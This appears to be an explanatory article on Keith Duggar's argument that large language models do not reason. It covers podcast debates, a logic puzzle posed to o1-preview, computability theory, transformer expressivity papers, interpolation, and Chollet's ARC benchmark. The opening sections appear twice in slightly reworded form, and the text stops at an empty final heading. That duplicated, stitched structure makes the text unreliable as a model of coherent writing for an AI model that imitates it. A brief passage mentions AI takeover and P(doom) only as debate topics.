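# Keith Duggar's skepticism that large language models genuinely reason

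## Who is Keith Duggar, and what has he said about reasoning in language models?

Keith Duggar holds a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is a regular co-host of Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a podcast about artificial intelligence. In 2024 he argued on the show that large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, do not reason in the full sense. His main argument comes from the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a given kind of machine can solve at all. Others in the field dispute both the argument and its relevance, and the models have changed a great deal since he made it.

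Machine Learning Street Talk has published episodes since April 2020. An early description of the channel listed Duggar as one of its three managers, with Tim Scarfe and Yannic Kilcher. Scarfe now runs the show, which credits Duggar with "regular appearances". Duggar was on the panel in November 2020 for an episode about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Most episodes are interviews, and several guests, including the AI researchers François Chollet and Subbarao Kambhampati, have been sceptical about machine reasoning and made their own arguments. Some listeners seem to have attributed guests' views to Duggar.

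### The model under discussion

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. To answer a question, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text.

Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. A model asked for 17 × 24 might first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before answering 408. The partial results become part of the network's input for the next step, so the text works like scratch paper.

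A reasoning model is an LLM trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training adjusts the network to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. OpenAI's o1 was the first widely used model of this kind. The company released a version called o1-preview on 12 September 2024. In an announcement read out by the hosts of *The Evolution of AI Reasoning*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, OpenAI described o1 as "trained with reinforcement learning to perform complex reasoning" and wrote that it can produce a long internal chain of thought before it responds.

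OpenAI had thus put the word "reasoning" into the description of a product, and Duggar and Scarfe took issue with the word within days.

### What Duggar argued about o1

The two hosts recorded an episode without guests, "Is o1-preview reasoning?", and released it by 18 September. Machine Learning Street Talk's show notes contain a short description and a list of chapters. They do not identify which host held which view, but the chapter order shows how the argument was structured. The hosts began with the computational limits of AI systems and spent about eight minutes on "Neural Networks vs. Turing Machines". They then spent another eight minutes on "What is Reasoning?" before turning to chain of thought.

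Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, attributes the argument about computation to Duggar by name. He responded to the episode on 18 September and then invited Duggar on. In his notes to their debate, he described its first topic as "Keith's distinction" between Turing machines and finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, while a Turing machine has a fixed program and a tape that can grow without limit. Duggar classes current LLMs as finite-state automata and believes this affects what they can do.

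Duggar's definition of reasoning is harder to establish, because neither podcast's notes quote one from him. Nutshell's *Exploring the Intricacies of Neural Networks and Reasoning in AI*, a machine-made summary of the o1 episode, places a discussion of how reasoning relates to "effective computation" between about the twelfth and the eighteenth minute. An effective computation is a procedure that follows exact, mechanical steps and reaches its result after finitely many of them, like long division. According to the summary, the hosts distinguished reasoning from effective computation and added that reasoning involves knowledge and inference. The summary is unreliable about who said what, since it attributes several remarks to Elon Musk, who was not there. Effective computation was therefore probably central to the discussion of what reasoning is, but it is unproven that Duggar made it his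 definition.

The gap matters because the verdict on LLMs depends on the exact wording. If reasoning means carrying out an effective computation to find something out, then a model that correctly works through 17 × 24 on its scratch paper has reasoned, at least that once, and perhaps a pocket calculator has too. If a reasoner must instead be able, in principle, to carry out any effective computation, however much memory it needs, then a machine with fixed memory fails whatever it gets right, but a person without pencil and paper seems to fail too. Shapira evidently saw this objection, since one chapter of the debate is about whether the celebrated mathematician Terence Tao is a Turing machine. If the definition requires knowledge as well as computation, we also have to decide what a model must have before we can say that it knows something.

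The hosts still saw uses for the models. They gave one chapter to "LLMs as cognitive tools" and two to writing code with AI, one of them headed "strengths and limitations". Throughout, they insisted on human oversight. This suggests they agreed that a model can be a good assistant to someone who checks its work. That view is compatible with Duggar's theoretical point, since the person checking can supply what the model lacks.

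### The pillar puzzle

For the last part of the argument, the hosts gave o1-preview a logic puzzle on air. A pillar has four holes spaced evenly around it, each containing a switch that points up or down and that the player cannot see. On each turn, the player may reach into any two holes, feel the switches, and change either, both, or neither. The player wins if all four switches then point the same way. Otherwise, the pillar spins and stops in a random position, so the player no longer knows which hole is which. The task is to find a procedure that is certain to win within six turns.

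Five turns are enough because, after every spin, the player can still choose between opposite holes and neighbouring holes. That choice carries information even though the player can no longer tell which hole is which.

| Turn | Holes | Action | What the player knows if the pillar spins again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two opposite | Set both switches up | One opposite pair is up |
| 2 | Two neighbouring | Set both up | Three switches are up and one is down |
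| 3 | Two opposite | If one is down, set it up and win; if both are up, turn one down | Two neighbours are up, the other two are down |
| 4 | Two neighbouring | Flip both | The switches alternate: up, down, up, down |
| 5 | Two opposite | Flip both | The player has won |

The second turn works because any neighbouring pair contains one switch from the opposite pair that the player has just set and one from the other pair. People tend to miss the third turn because it requires turning a switch the "wrong" way. On the fourth turn, flipping both switches wins if they match and leaves the alternating pattern if they differ, which the fifth turn resolves.

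A solution to the puzzle must always work, so the tempting method of setting every switch one touches to up is wrong. After the second turn at most one switch is still down, and the chance of touching it on each later turn is one half. Over the four remaining turns, this method fails at most one time in sixteen.

The model did not find the procedure. According to Nutshell's summary, the hosts spent roughly eighteen minutes pointing out errors in the first answer, giving hints about symmetry and the need for a guaranteed method, and finding fault with the revised answers. They also discussed how much steering the model needed, which fits the episode's emphasis on oversight. The failure has stronger support than the summary alone, since three weeks later Doom Debates still listed the puzzle as one that "LLMs can't solve yet".

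The failure refutes the claim that o1-preview could solve every puzzle of this size, but it is almost worthless as an estimate of the model's ability. A model that solved the puzzle nine times in ten would still fail a single trial one time in ten, and by the usual statistical standard one failure rules out only success rates above 95 percent. The repeated attempts add less evidence than they seem to, because the model wrote each new answer with its earlier wrong answers still in the text. In Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a journalist reported the same month that o1-preview had solved every text puzzle from his earlier articles, and that he found it hard to invent ones it could not solve. Neither he nor the hosts chose their puzzles at random, so the two results do not conflict.

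A more basic difficulty with using the pillar problem as evidence for Duggar's main thesis is that solving it doesn't require an unlimited tape. Four switches have only sixteen possible settings, and the winning procedure has five steps, so a finite-state automaton with a handful of states can carry it out. The lack of an unlimited tape therefore doesn't explain o1-preview's failure. Shapira and Duggar spent a chapter of their debate on what the problem illustrates, but I think it illustrates at most an ordinary weakness in finding a short plan.

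## Who is Keith Duggar, and what has he said about reasoning in language models?

Keith Duggar is a regular co-host of Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a podcast about artificial intelligence, and has a doctorate from MIT. In 2024 he argued on the show that large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, do not reason in the full sense. His main argument comes from the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a given kind of machine can solve at all. Critics dispute both the argument and its relevance, and the models have changed a great deal since he made it.

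Machine Learning Street Talk has published episodes since April 2020. In an early description, the channel named Duggar as one of its three managers, with Tim Scarfe and Yannic Kilcher. Scarfe now runs the show, which credits Duggar with "regular appearances". Duggar was already on the panel in November 2020 for an episode on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Most episodes are interviews, and some guests, including the AI researchers François Chollet and Subbarao Kambhampati, are sceptical about machine reasoning for their own reasons, so a listener can easily mistake a guest's view for a host's.

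### The model under discussion

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. To answer a question, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. A model asked for 17 × 24 might first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before answering 408. The partial results are then in the text that the network reads at its next step, so this text serves as a kind of scratch paper.

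A reasoning model is an LLM with further training, usually by reinforcement learning, that makes it write a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring procedure rates them, and training adjusts the network to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. OpenAI's o1 was the first widely used reasoning model, and the company released a version called o1-preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's announcement, which the hosts read out in *The Evolution of AI Reasoning*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, described o1 as "trained with reinforcement learning to perform complex reasoning" and able to produce a long internal chain of thought before it responds.

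OpenAI had put the word "reasoning" into the description of a product, and Duggar and Scarfe took it up within days.

### What Duggar argued about o1

The two hosts recorded an episode without guests, "Is o1-preview reasoning?", and released it by 18 September. Machine Learning Street Talk's show notes contain a short description and a list of chapters, and do not separate the views by speaker. The chapter order does show how the argument was structured. The hosts began with the computational limits of AI systems and spent about eight minutes on "Neural Networks vs. Turing Machines". They then discussed "What is Reasoning?" for another eight minutes before turning to chain of thought.

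Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, attributes the argument about computation to Duggar. He responded to the episode on 18 September and then debated Duggar on his own show. In his notes to the debate, he described its first topic as "Keith's distinction" between Turing machines and finite-state automata, and whether it helps to explain the limits of current LLMs. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, while a Turing machine has a fixed program and a tape that can grow without limit. Duggar classes current LLMs with finite-state automata.

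How he defines reasoning is harder to establish, because neither podcast's notes quote a definition from him. Nutshell's *Exploring the Intricacies of Neural Networks and Reasoning in AI*, a machine-made summary of the o1 episode, places a discussion of how reasoning relates to "effective computation" between about the twelfth and the eighteenth minute. An effective computation is a procedure that follows exact, mechanical steps and reaches its result after finitely many of them, like long division. According to the summary, the hosts distinguished the two ideas and also tied reasoning to knowledge and inference. The summary is unreliable about who said what, since it attributes several remarks to Elon Musk, who was not there. Effective computation was probably central to the discussion, but whether Duggar used it to define reasoning is unproven.

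The gap matters because whether LLMs count as reasoning depends on the exact wording of the definition. If reasoning just means carrying out an effective computation to find something out, then a model that correctly works through 17 × 24 on its scratch paper has reasoned in that instance, and so perhaps has a pocket calculator. If a reasoner must be able, in principle, to carry out any effective computation, however much memory it needs, then a machine with fixed memory fails whatever it gets right, but a person without pencil and paper seems to fail too. The debate with Shapira reached this problem in a chapter on whether the mathematician Terence Tao is a Turing machine. If the definition requires knowledge as well as computation, we also have to decide what a model must have before we can say it knows something.

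The hosts still thought a model could be a good assistant to someone who checks its work. They gave one chapter to "LLMs as cognitive tools" and the last to the strengths and limitations of coding with AI, and they insisted throughout on human oversight. The notes support attributing this view only to the two men jointly, but it is consistent with Duggar's theoretical point, since a person who supervises the model can supply some of what it lacks.

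### The pillar puzzle

The hosts also gave o1-preview a logic puzzle on air. A pillar has four holes spaced evenly around it, each containing a switch that points up or down. The player cannot see the switches. On each turn the player may reach into any two holes, feel the switches and change either, both or neither. The player wins if all four switches then point the same way. Otherwise the pillar spins and stops in a random position, so the player no longer knows which hole is which. The task is to find a procedure that is certain to win within six turns.

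Five turns are enough. After every spin the player can still choose between opposite and neighbouring holes, and the solution depends on that choice.

| Turn | Holes | Action | What the player knows if the pillar spins again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two opposite | Set both switches up | One opposite pair is up |
| 2 | Two neighbouring | Set both up | Three switches are up and one is down |
| 3 | Two opposite | If one is down, set it up and win; if both are up, turn one down | Two neighbours are up, the other two are down |
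| 4 | Two neighbouring | Flip both | The switches alternate: up, down, up, down |
| 5 | Two opposite | Flip both | No further spin: the player has won |

The second turn works because any neighbouring pair includes one switch from the opposite pair the player has just set and one from the other pair. The third turn is the counterintuitive one, since the player may have to turn a switch the "wrong" way. On the fourth, flipping the two switches wins if they match and otherwise leaves the alternating pattern, which the fifth turn resolves.

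The solution must guarantee a win, so it is wrong, though tempting, to keep setting every switch one touches to up. After the second turn at most one switch is still down, and the player has a one in two chance of touching it on each later turn. Over the four remaining turns, this method fails at most one time in sixteen.

The model did not find the procedure. According to Nutshell's summary, the hosts spent roughly eighteen minutes on the attempts, pointing out errors in the first answer, giving hints, and then finding fault with the revised answers too. They also discussed how much steering the model needed, which fits the episode's emphasis on oversight. Three weeks later, in his notes for Doom Debates, Shapira still called the puzzle one that "LLMs can't solve yet", which is better evidence of the failure than the summary.

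One failure shows that o1-preview could not be relied on for every puzzle of this size, but it is almost useless as an estimate of the model's ability. By the usual statistical standard, one failure rules out only success rates above 95 percent, so a model that solved the puzzle nine times in ten could easily have produced it. The repeated attempts add less evidence than they seem to, because each wrong answer stayed in the text from which the model wrote the next one. In the same month, Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reported that o1-preview had solved every text puzzle from the journalist's earlier articles, and that he found it surprisingly hard to invent ones it could not solve. The two results do not conflict, because neither he nor the hosts chose their puzzles at random.

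The pillar puzzle is also odd evidence for Duggar's main thesis. Four switches have only sixteen possible settings, and the winning procedure has five steps, so a finite-state automaton with a handful of states can carry it out. The lack of an unlimited tape therefore does not explain o1-preview's failure. At most, the failure is evidence of an ordinary weakness in finding a short plan, which better training might fix.

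### Interpolation, retrieval and understanding

The documents give only weak support to a common summary of Duggar's position, that LLMs merely "interpolate or retrieve", meaning that they blend nearby training examples or reproduce stored patterns. Neither "interpolate" nor "retrieve" appears in the chapter titles of the o1 episode. The hosts did talk in these terms, since Nutshell locates passages on interpolation and on matching a question against a huge store of worked explanations, but it is unclear which host was speaking. The documents tie the contrast between reasoning and retrieval much more firmly to Kambhampati, whose paper on it appears among the references to his own interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Do o1 models search?*.

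The two complaints are easy to confuse. The claim that a model retrieves its answers is about where those answers come from, and people can test it by changing a familiar problem until the stored answer no longer fits. Duggar's argument is about which procedures a machine can carry out at all, whatever its training data contained. A system without the memory limit could still do nothing but look things up, and a machine with fixed memory can work out a new answer if the problem is small enough.

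A single failure, such as the one on the pillar puzzle, can do little to separate these accounts. The puzzle is an old one in a new setting. Martin Gardner publicised a version with glasses on a revolving tray in *Scientific American* in February 1979, and its solution has been in print for decades. The new setting may have kept the model from matching the puzzle to the old solution, as the retrieval account would predict, or the model may simply have planned badly.

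Duggar and Scarfe returned to the subject on 11 October 2024, in a second episode without guests, recorded just after Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's chapter times, they spent the first half hour on computation again, including the difficulty of training systems to be Turing-complete (able to run any program a Turing machine can run). They ended that part with "hybrid systems" as a future direction, so they were evidently discussing a limit that engineers might get round.

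They then discussed the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside think the answers come from a native speaker. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. The notes do not record which host accepted this conclusion, so it cannot be attributed to Duggar. It also differs from his objection, which is that LLMs have too little computational power. More power would address that objection but not Searle's, which applies to every program, including one that runs on a Turing machine with unlimited tape.

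### Doubt about reasoning and worry about AI

Shapira, whose show exists to warn of human extinction from AI, seems to have been surprised that someone who denies that LLMs reason could still worry about the dangers of AI. He titled the debate, published on 8 October 2024, "Dr. Keith Duggar has a high P(doom)?!" P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. In his notes for Doom Debates, Shapira promises that Duggar's figure "might shock you" but does not give it, so "high" is Shapira's description.

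According to the chapters, the two men spent much of the two-hour conversation on risk after discussing automata. They compared extinction by nuclear war with extinction by AI, and discussed whether intelligence is enough for a takeover and whether people could build only narrow AI, meaning systems confined to particular tasks. The longest stretch, more than twenty minutes, was on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If it is true, greater intelligence alone does not ensure good aims. The notes do not include Duggar's position on it.

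The two attitudes are compatible. His argument was about the LLMs of 2024, and later systems may not share their limits. A system can also do harm without reasoning in a demanding sense. One that plans badly can still be dangerous if people give it control of something important. The hosts' insistence on human oversight makes more sense if they assume this than if they assume that weak reasoning makes a system safe.

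## Does the theory of computation show that language models cannot reason?

A finite-state automaton reads a string one symbol at a time. Its only memory is its current state, and a table gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. The automaton accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. Two states are enough to check whether a string of 0s and 1s of any length contains an odd number of 1s, because the machine only has to switch state at every 1.

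A Turing machine also follows a table, but it has an unlimited tape. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell of the tape, and the table determines which symbol it writes there, which state it enters and whether it moves one cell left or right. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, a Turing machine can carry out any effective computation.

The tape lets a Turing machine recognize patterns that no finite automaton can, such as strings of some number of a's followed by equally many b's (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on). Suppose an automaton with three states accepts all of these strings and no others. Because it has only three states, at least two of the four strings a, aa, aaa and aaaa must leave it in the same state. If those two are aa and aaaa, the machine responds identically to whatever comes next, so because it accepts aabb, it also accepts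 aaaabb, which is wrong. Extra states only postpone the failure, since a machine with a thousand states must end in the same state for two of the first 1,001 counts of a's. A Turing machine can cross off one a and one b, go back, and repeat until nothing is left. The same program works for every length, and longer strings just take up more tape.

### From the distinction to a verdict on LLMs

The distinction alone implies nothing about reasoning. Written out in full, the argument needs these steps:

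1. A trained LLM has a fixed amount of memory, so it is a finite-state automaton.
2. Reasoning in the full sense requires memory that can grow with the problem.
3. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting them in many small steps to reduce their errors, does not find programs that make use of growing memory.
4. Therefore LLMs do not reason in the full sense.

Only the claim about fixed memory can be securely attributed to Duggar. The claim that reasoning requires growing memory is a reconstruction. The argument depends on something like it to connect automata with reasoning, but Duggar might not accept this wording, depending on how he defines reasoning. The claim about training has partial support, since Duggar discussed the subject on Machine Learning Street Talk and on Doom Debates, where he and Shapira spent nine minutes on training LLMs with "Turing-complete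 feedback", but his conclusion is not in the notes. The argument depends on this claim anyway, because without it engineers could remove the limit by attaching more memory.

### How small is a finite memory?

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window limits how many it can process at once. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 has 50,000^1,000 possible full windows, or about 10^4699, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. So the model is finite, but a machine with that many states could count far more a's than anyone will ever write down.

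Laptops are finite too. One with 16 gigabytes of memory has a fixed number of possible memory contents, a number about 39 billion digits long. Brains are presumably finite as well, so if finiteness rules out reasoning, humans cannot reason either.

Shapira's objection seems to have been of this kind, although his notes give chapter titles, not his wording. In his September 2024 reaction episode, he spent under five minutes on computability, which concerns what a machine could do with unlimited resources, and almost seventeen on complexity theory, which concerns how much time and memory a task takes. A week later he spent another eleven minutes on whether LLMs are automata or Turing machines, and linked to an essay on the mistake of arguing by definition. One chapter of the October debate is titled "Do We Need >1MB of Context?" A megabyte is eight million bits, and the number of different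 values it can hold has about 2.4 million digits. The title suggests a challenge to Duggar to name a piece of reasoning that needs more than a megabyte.

According to the Doom Debates chapter list, Shapira conceded a point five minutes into the discussion of whether LLMs are Turing machines. The list doesn't include what he conceded, but my best guess is the literal point that a bare LLM with a fixed context window is a finite machine. The two men then went through examples, spending fifteen minutes on how people and LLMs factor numbers.

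The notes do not record Duggar's reply either, but the factoring example suggests a good one. A person who has learned to factor a number by trying each possible divisor in turn can use the same method on a longer number, given more paper. Similarly, a laptop program for comparing a's with b's can handle longer strings, unchanged, if the laptop's owner installs more memory. That is why it is useful to think of a laptop as a Turing machine that might run out of tape. On this reply, an LLM's finiteness is irrelevant, and the question is whether it has learned a procedure that would keep working if someone lengthened its window.

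The figure of 10^4699 also overstates what the model can do. Suppose it reads a long run of a's, one token each, through a window of 1,000 tokens that slides along the text. Once the window contains only a's, the model cannot distinguish 1,001 of them from 1,000, so it loses count there and not at 10^4699. The model has ample memory for a tally, which would need only four digits, but it fills that memory with the a's themselves.

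### What a transformer can compute

Current LLMs are transformers, networks in which each token's representation can draw directly on those of all earlier tokens in the context window. Whether a transformer with ideal weights could carry out a given procedure is a mathematical question. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that this depends on how many intermediate tokens the transformer may write before it answers.

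| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of circuits with a fixed number of layers, which excludes some that finite-state automata solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more; still not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Everything a finite-state automaton can solve, and possibly more |
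| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the top two rows depend on unproven conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. If the conjectures are true, "finite-state automaton" is a poor description of an LLM. A transformer that answers immediately is weaker than some automata, because it has the same number of layers however long the input is, while an automaton takes a step for every symbol. But with enough scratch paper, a transformer is much stronger than any automaton.

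In the proof behind the stronger results, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, generating one token for each of the machine's steps. Before each step, the network must search its earlier text for the symbol it last wrote in the current tape cell. Merrill and Sabharwal designed a lookup that finds the right position by converting numbers into vectors whose inner product equals 1 only when the numbers match.

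This is a result about an idealised network. Its window grows with the problem so that it can look back at everything it has written, an ability Duggar denies that LLMs have. Its numerical precision also grows, but slowly. Numbering a million positions takes 20 bits, and doubling the length adds one more. The constructions also need a simplified form of attention and a small change to a standard component. The growing precision may not matter much. According to the literature review in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues kept the precision finite and the number of layers constant, and chain of thought still let the transformer solve inherently serial problems, in which each step depends on the one before.

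In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without changing its weights. They started from a known Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols that can simulate every other Turing machine. They translated it into 2,027 rules, each of which turns a pair of neighbouring symbols into one or two new symbols, and put all the rules into the model's prompt. On each call, the model reads the prompt and two symbols from a long string, and its output is added to the end of the string. The reading position then moves along by one. They tested all 2,027 rules with the model's randomness switched off, and the model applied each one correctly.

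They concluded that the model is a general-purpose computer. However, the string can grow far beyond the context window, so ordinary software outside the network has to store it and pass the model two symbols at a time. That software supplies the tape, and the network replaces the table of rules. This is a legitimate role for the network, since every Turing machine has a finite controller, but Duggar can accept the theorem and still call the network itself finite. The result also depends on a small departure from the usual way of generating text. Sixteen of the rules produce two symbols instead of one, and only those rules make the string longer. Without them, the system could never use more space than its input takes up.

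The procedure is also impractically slow. Moving the simulated machine one cell to the right on a string of 100 symbols takes 980,400 calls to the model, according to the formula in the proof.

In the same paper, Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine under the same arrangement. I find this result more damaging to the whole line of argument. A 4-gram model is little more than a table of which symbols follow which short sequences, and hardly anyone would say that such a table reasons. So a system that can simulate a Turing machine, given an external string, doesn't necessarily reason. And if brains are finite, people reason without unlimited internal memory, so reasoning doesn't require it.

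### What training finds

A network might be able to represent a procedure that training never discovers. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested this with 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. They sorted the tasks by the kind of automaton each one requires. They trained every network on strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested it on strings of 41 to 500. Only a network that had learned the real procedure, rather than a shortcut, should handle the longer strings. They counted an average accuracy of 90 percent as success and took the best of ten training runs, which favours the networks.

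The transformers succeeded on only two of the 15 tasks. On the odd-or-even task, which needs just two states, they scored 52 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. More training data did not help.

Limited memory cannot explain why transformers fail on a task that needs only two states, so this result is weaker evidence for Duggar than it first appears. Delétang and colleagues did write that transformers cannot overcome the lack of "an extendable memory", but their other explanation fits this failure better. A transformer receives a code for each symbol's position, and at lengths beyond the training range the codes take values that did not occur in training. Activity in the network's first layer looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150.

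The same experiment also contradicts the strict claim that gradient descent does not find programs that use extra memory. Delétang and colleagues attached a tape to a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries an internal state forward, and trained it by gradient descent. On inputs of up to 500 symbols, it scored 100 percent on duplicating strings and on binary addition, where the transformers scored 53 and 54 percent. It failed on binary multiplication and square roots, so the experiment shows that gradient descent can find such programs only for simpler tasks.

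How much this reveals about a modern LLM is uncertain. Each network learned a single artificial task from scratch, and in the main experiment the transformers had to produce the whole answer at once, without chain of thought. According to Merrill and Sabharwal's results, transformers are weakest under that condition. Delétang and colleagues also cautioned that weights that could solve a task may exist even where their training did not find them.

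More recent theory has begun to cover training with chain of thought. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training can produce a step-by-step method that works on problems longer than those in the training data. The proof relies on assumptions about the task and the training, so it doesn't automatically apply to commercial LLMs. But one such result is enough to refute the claim that training never produces these methods.

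### Files and code

An LLM that can write files and run programs can save intermediate results to disk, clear its context window and read them back later, so its storage is not limited to the window. The disk can be as large as needed. Schuurmans had already shown in 2023 that an LLM with an external memory could simulate a universal Turing machine. Schuurmans and colleagues regarded that result as weaker than their later one because separate software interpreted the model's output and handled the memory, but this difference hardly matters to an argument about what the whole system can do.

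Running code makes a bigger difference than storage. To compare the number of a's and b's in a file, the model can write a program of a few lines, which is the same length whether the file has ten characters or a billion. The computer does the counting, so the model only has to write the program correctly and doesn't need its own counting procedure that works at lengths it never saw in training.

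A defender of Duggar's position could object that the computer, not the model, is then doing the reasoning. But a person who factors a large number on paper also uses external memory, and if we count the paper when we judge people, we should count the files when we judge LLMs.

Tools do not remove every difficulty, because many long tasks do not reduce to a short program. In those tasks the model itself has to decide what to do next, what to save and when to look it up again, and small errors add up. If each of 10,000 steps has a 99.99 percent chance of being right and one mistake ruins the result, the whole chain succeeds only about 37 percent of the time. A system can do much better by checking its work, but it has to learn to do so.

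The argument that LLMs cannot reason because they are finite-state automata therefore fails. A weaker claim still holds, that training on short problems often produces methods that break down on longer ones, and nothing in the design of a transformer prevents this. This claim concerns how reliable a particular model is at a particular problem length, with or without tools. People can test it by making the problems longer, and the result may change with the next model.

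## What do interpolation and retrieval mean, and what did Chollet and Kambhampati test?

Whether LLMs "merely interpolate", as sceptics often put it, depends on which of two meanings the sceptic has in mind.

In the strict sense, a new data point is an interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For example, the hull of three points on a sheet of paper is a triangle, and every point in the triangle is a weighted average of its corners. A point outside the hull is an extrapolation. In the loose sense, interpolation means blending nearby training examples, even if the new point lies outside the hull.

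Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that strict interpolation almost never happens in data with more than 100 dimensions. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in some direction, and extra dimensions add directions. Suppose there are 1,000 random training points with independent coordinates. On any one coordinate, a new point has a 99.8 percent chance of landing between the lowest and highest training values. The chance that it does so on all of 1,000 coordinates is about 14 percent, and on all of 3,072, the number in a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph, about 0.2 percent. These figures overstate the chance of interpolation, because a point can be within range on every coordinate and still be outside the hull.

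Adding training data helps very slowly. For points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, the training set needs about 2^(d/2)/d points before a new one is likely to fall inside the hull. In 100 dimensions, that is already around 11 trillion points.

The pixels of real images are not independent, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard image collections. They looked at the raw pixels and at the 512 numbers that a trained network computes to represent each image. When they used 10 of the 512 numbers, at least 90 percent of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30 numbers, the share fell to 14 percent for handwritten digits and at most 1 percent for the two collections of photographs.

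They concluded that successful networks extrapolate all the time, and that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will handle new cases. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) made much the same geometric point a year earlier.

This refutes the strict claim but not the loose one. For example, a new point on a circle always lies outside the polygon formed by the points already marked on it, so it is an extrapolation in the strict sense. But a model that has learned to describe each point by its angle can still answer by averaging the two nearest neighbours. People who say that LLMs interpolate usually mean something like this averaging, which measurements of convex hulls cannot rule out.

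Machine Learning Street Talk discussed the dispute in a 2022 episode with LeCun and Balestriero. According to the show notes, LeCun thinks it "specious" to call neural networks interpolators, and the discussion "completely changed" how the hosts thought about them. The hosts spent almost twenty minutes of their introduction on interpolation. The notes don't list an interviewer or panel, so they don't show whether Duggar took either side.

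### Chollet on skill and intelligence

Testing the loose claim requires problems on which blending old examples would not help. François Chollet tried to design some, starting from his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

Chollet distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks. A developer can buy skill with enough training data or by building the solution in, so a high score alone reveals little about intelligence. His measure takes account of three other quantities. Priors are what the system has before it starts learning, including anything its designers built in. Experience is the data and practice it then gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has already met. Leaving out the technical details, the measure is an average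 over many tasks of

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Two people who reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, have equal skill, but the first learned far more efficiently. Chollet's full formula measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would complete the task. No general method can compute those lengths, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring a particular system.

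*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, treats skill-acquisition efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that it captures everything people intuitively mean by the word.

### A small ARC task

Chollet's paper also introduced the first ARC benchmark, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks call for priors that young children have, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry, and not for knowledge of the world. Here is a task in the same style, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

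```
Example 1          Example 2          Example 3          Test

0 0 0    0 0 0     0 3 0    0 3 0     0 2 0    0 2 0     0 0 0    ? ? ?
2 0 0 -> 2 2 2     0 0 0 -> 0 3 0     0 0 0 -> 0 2 0     0 0 0 -> ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 3 0     0 0 0    0 2 0     0 4 0    ? ? ?
```

The first two examples fit at least two rules. Colour 2 may make a row and colour 3 a column, or a line may run from the coloured cell straight across to the opposite edge. The third example rules out the colour rule, so the answer is a column of 4s.

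The test grid is an extrapolation in the strict sense, because the bottom middle cell is empty in all three example inputs and no weighted average of them could put a 4 there. But almost any new photograph is also an extrapolation in this sense. The task is hard because the solver has to choose the right rule from so little evidence.

The score on such a task shows only whether the answer is right. A network trained on a million line-drawing puzzles might also produce the column of 4s, but by Chollet's measure it would deserve much less credit than a child who had never seen one. He kept some of the tasks private so that nobody could train on them, but developers can still train on similar ones. A benchmark score should therefore be reported with a description of the training behind it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of later work, reports a cost analysis in which systems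 with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Cost is easier to measure than experience, but the two are different.

### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

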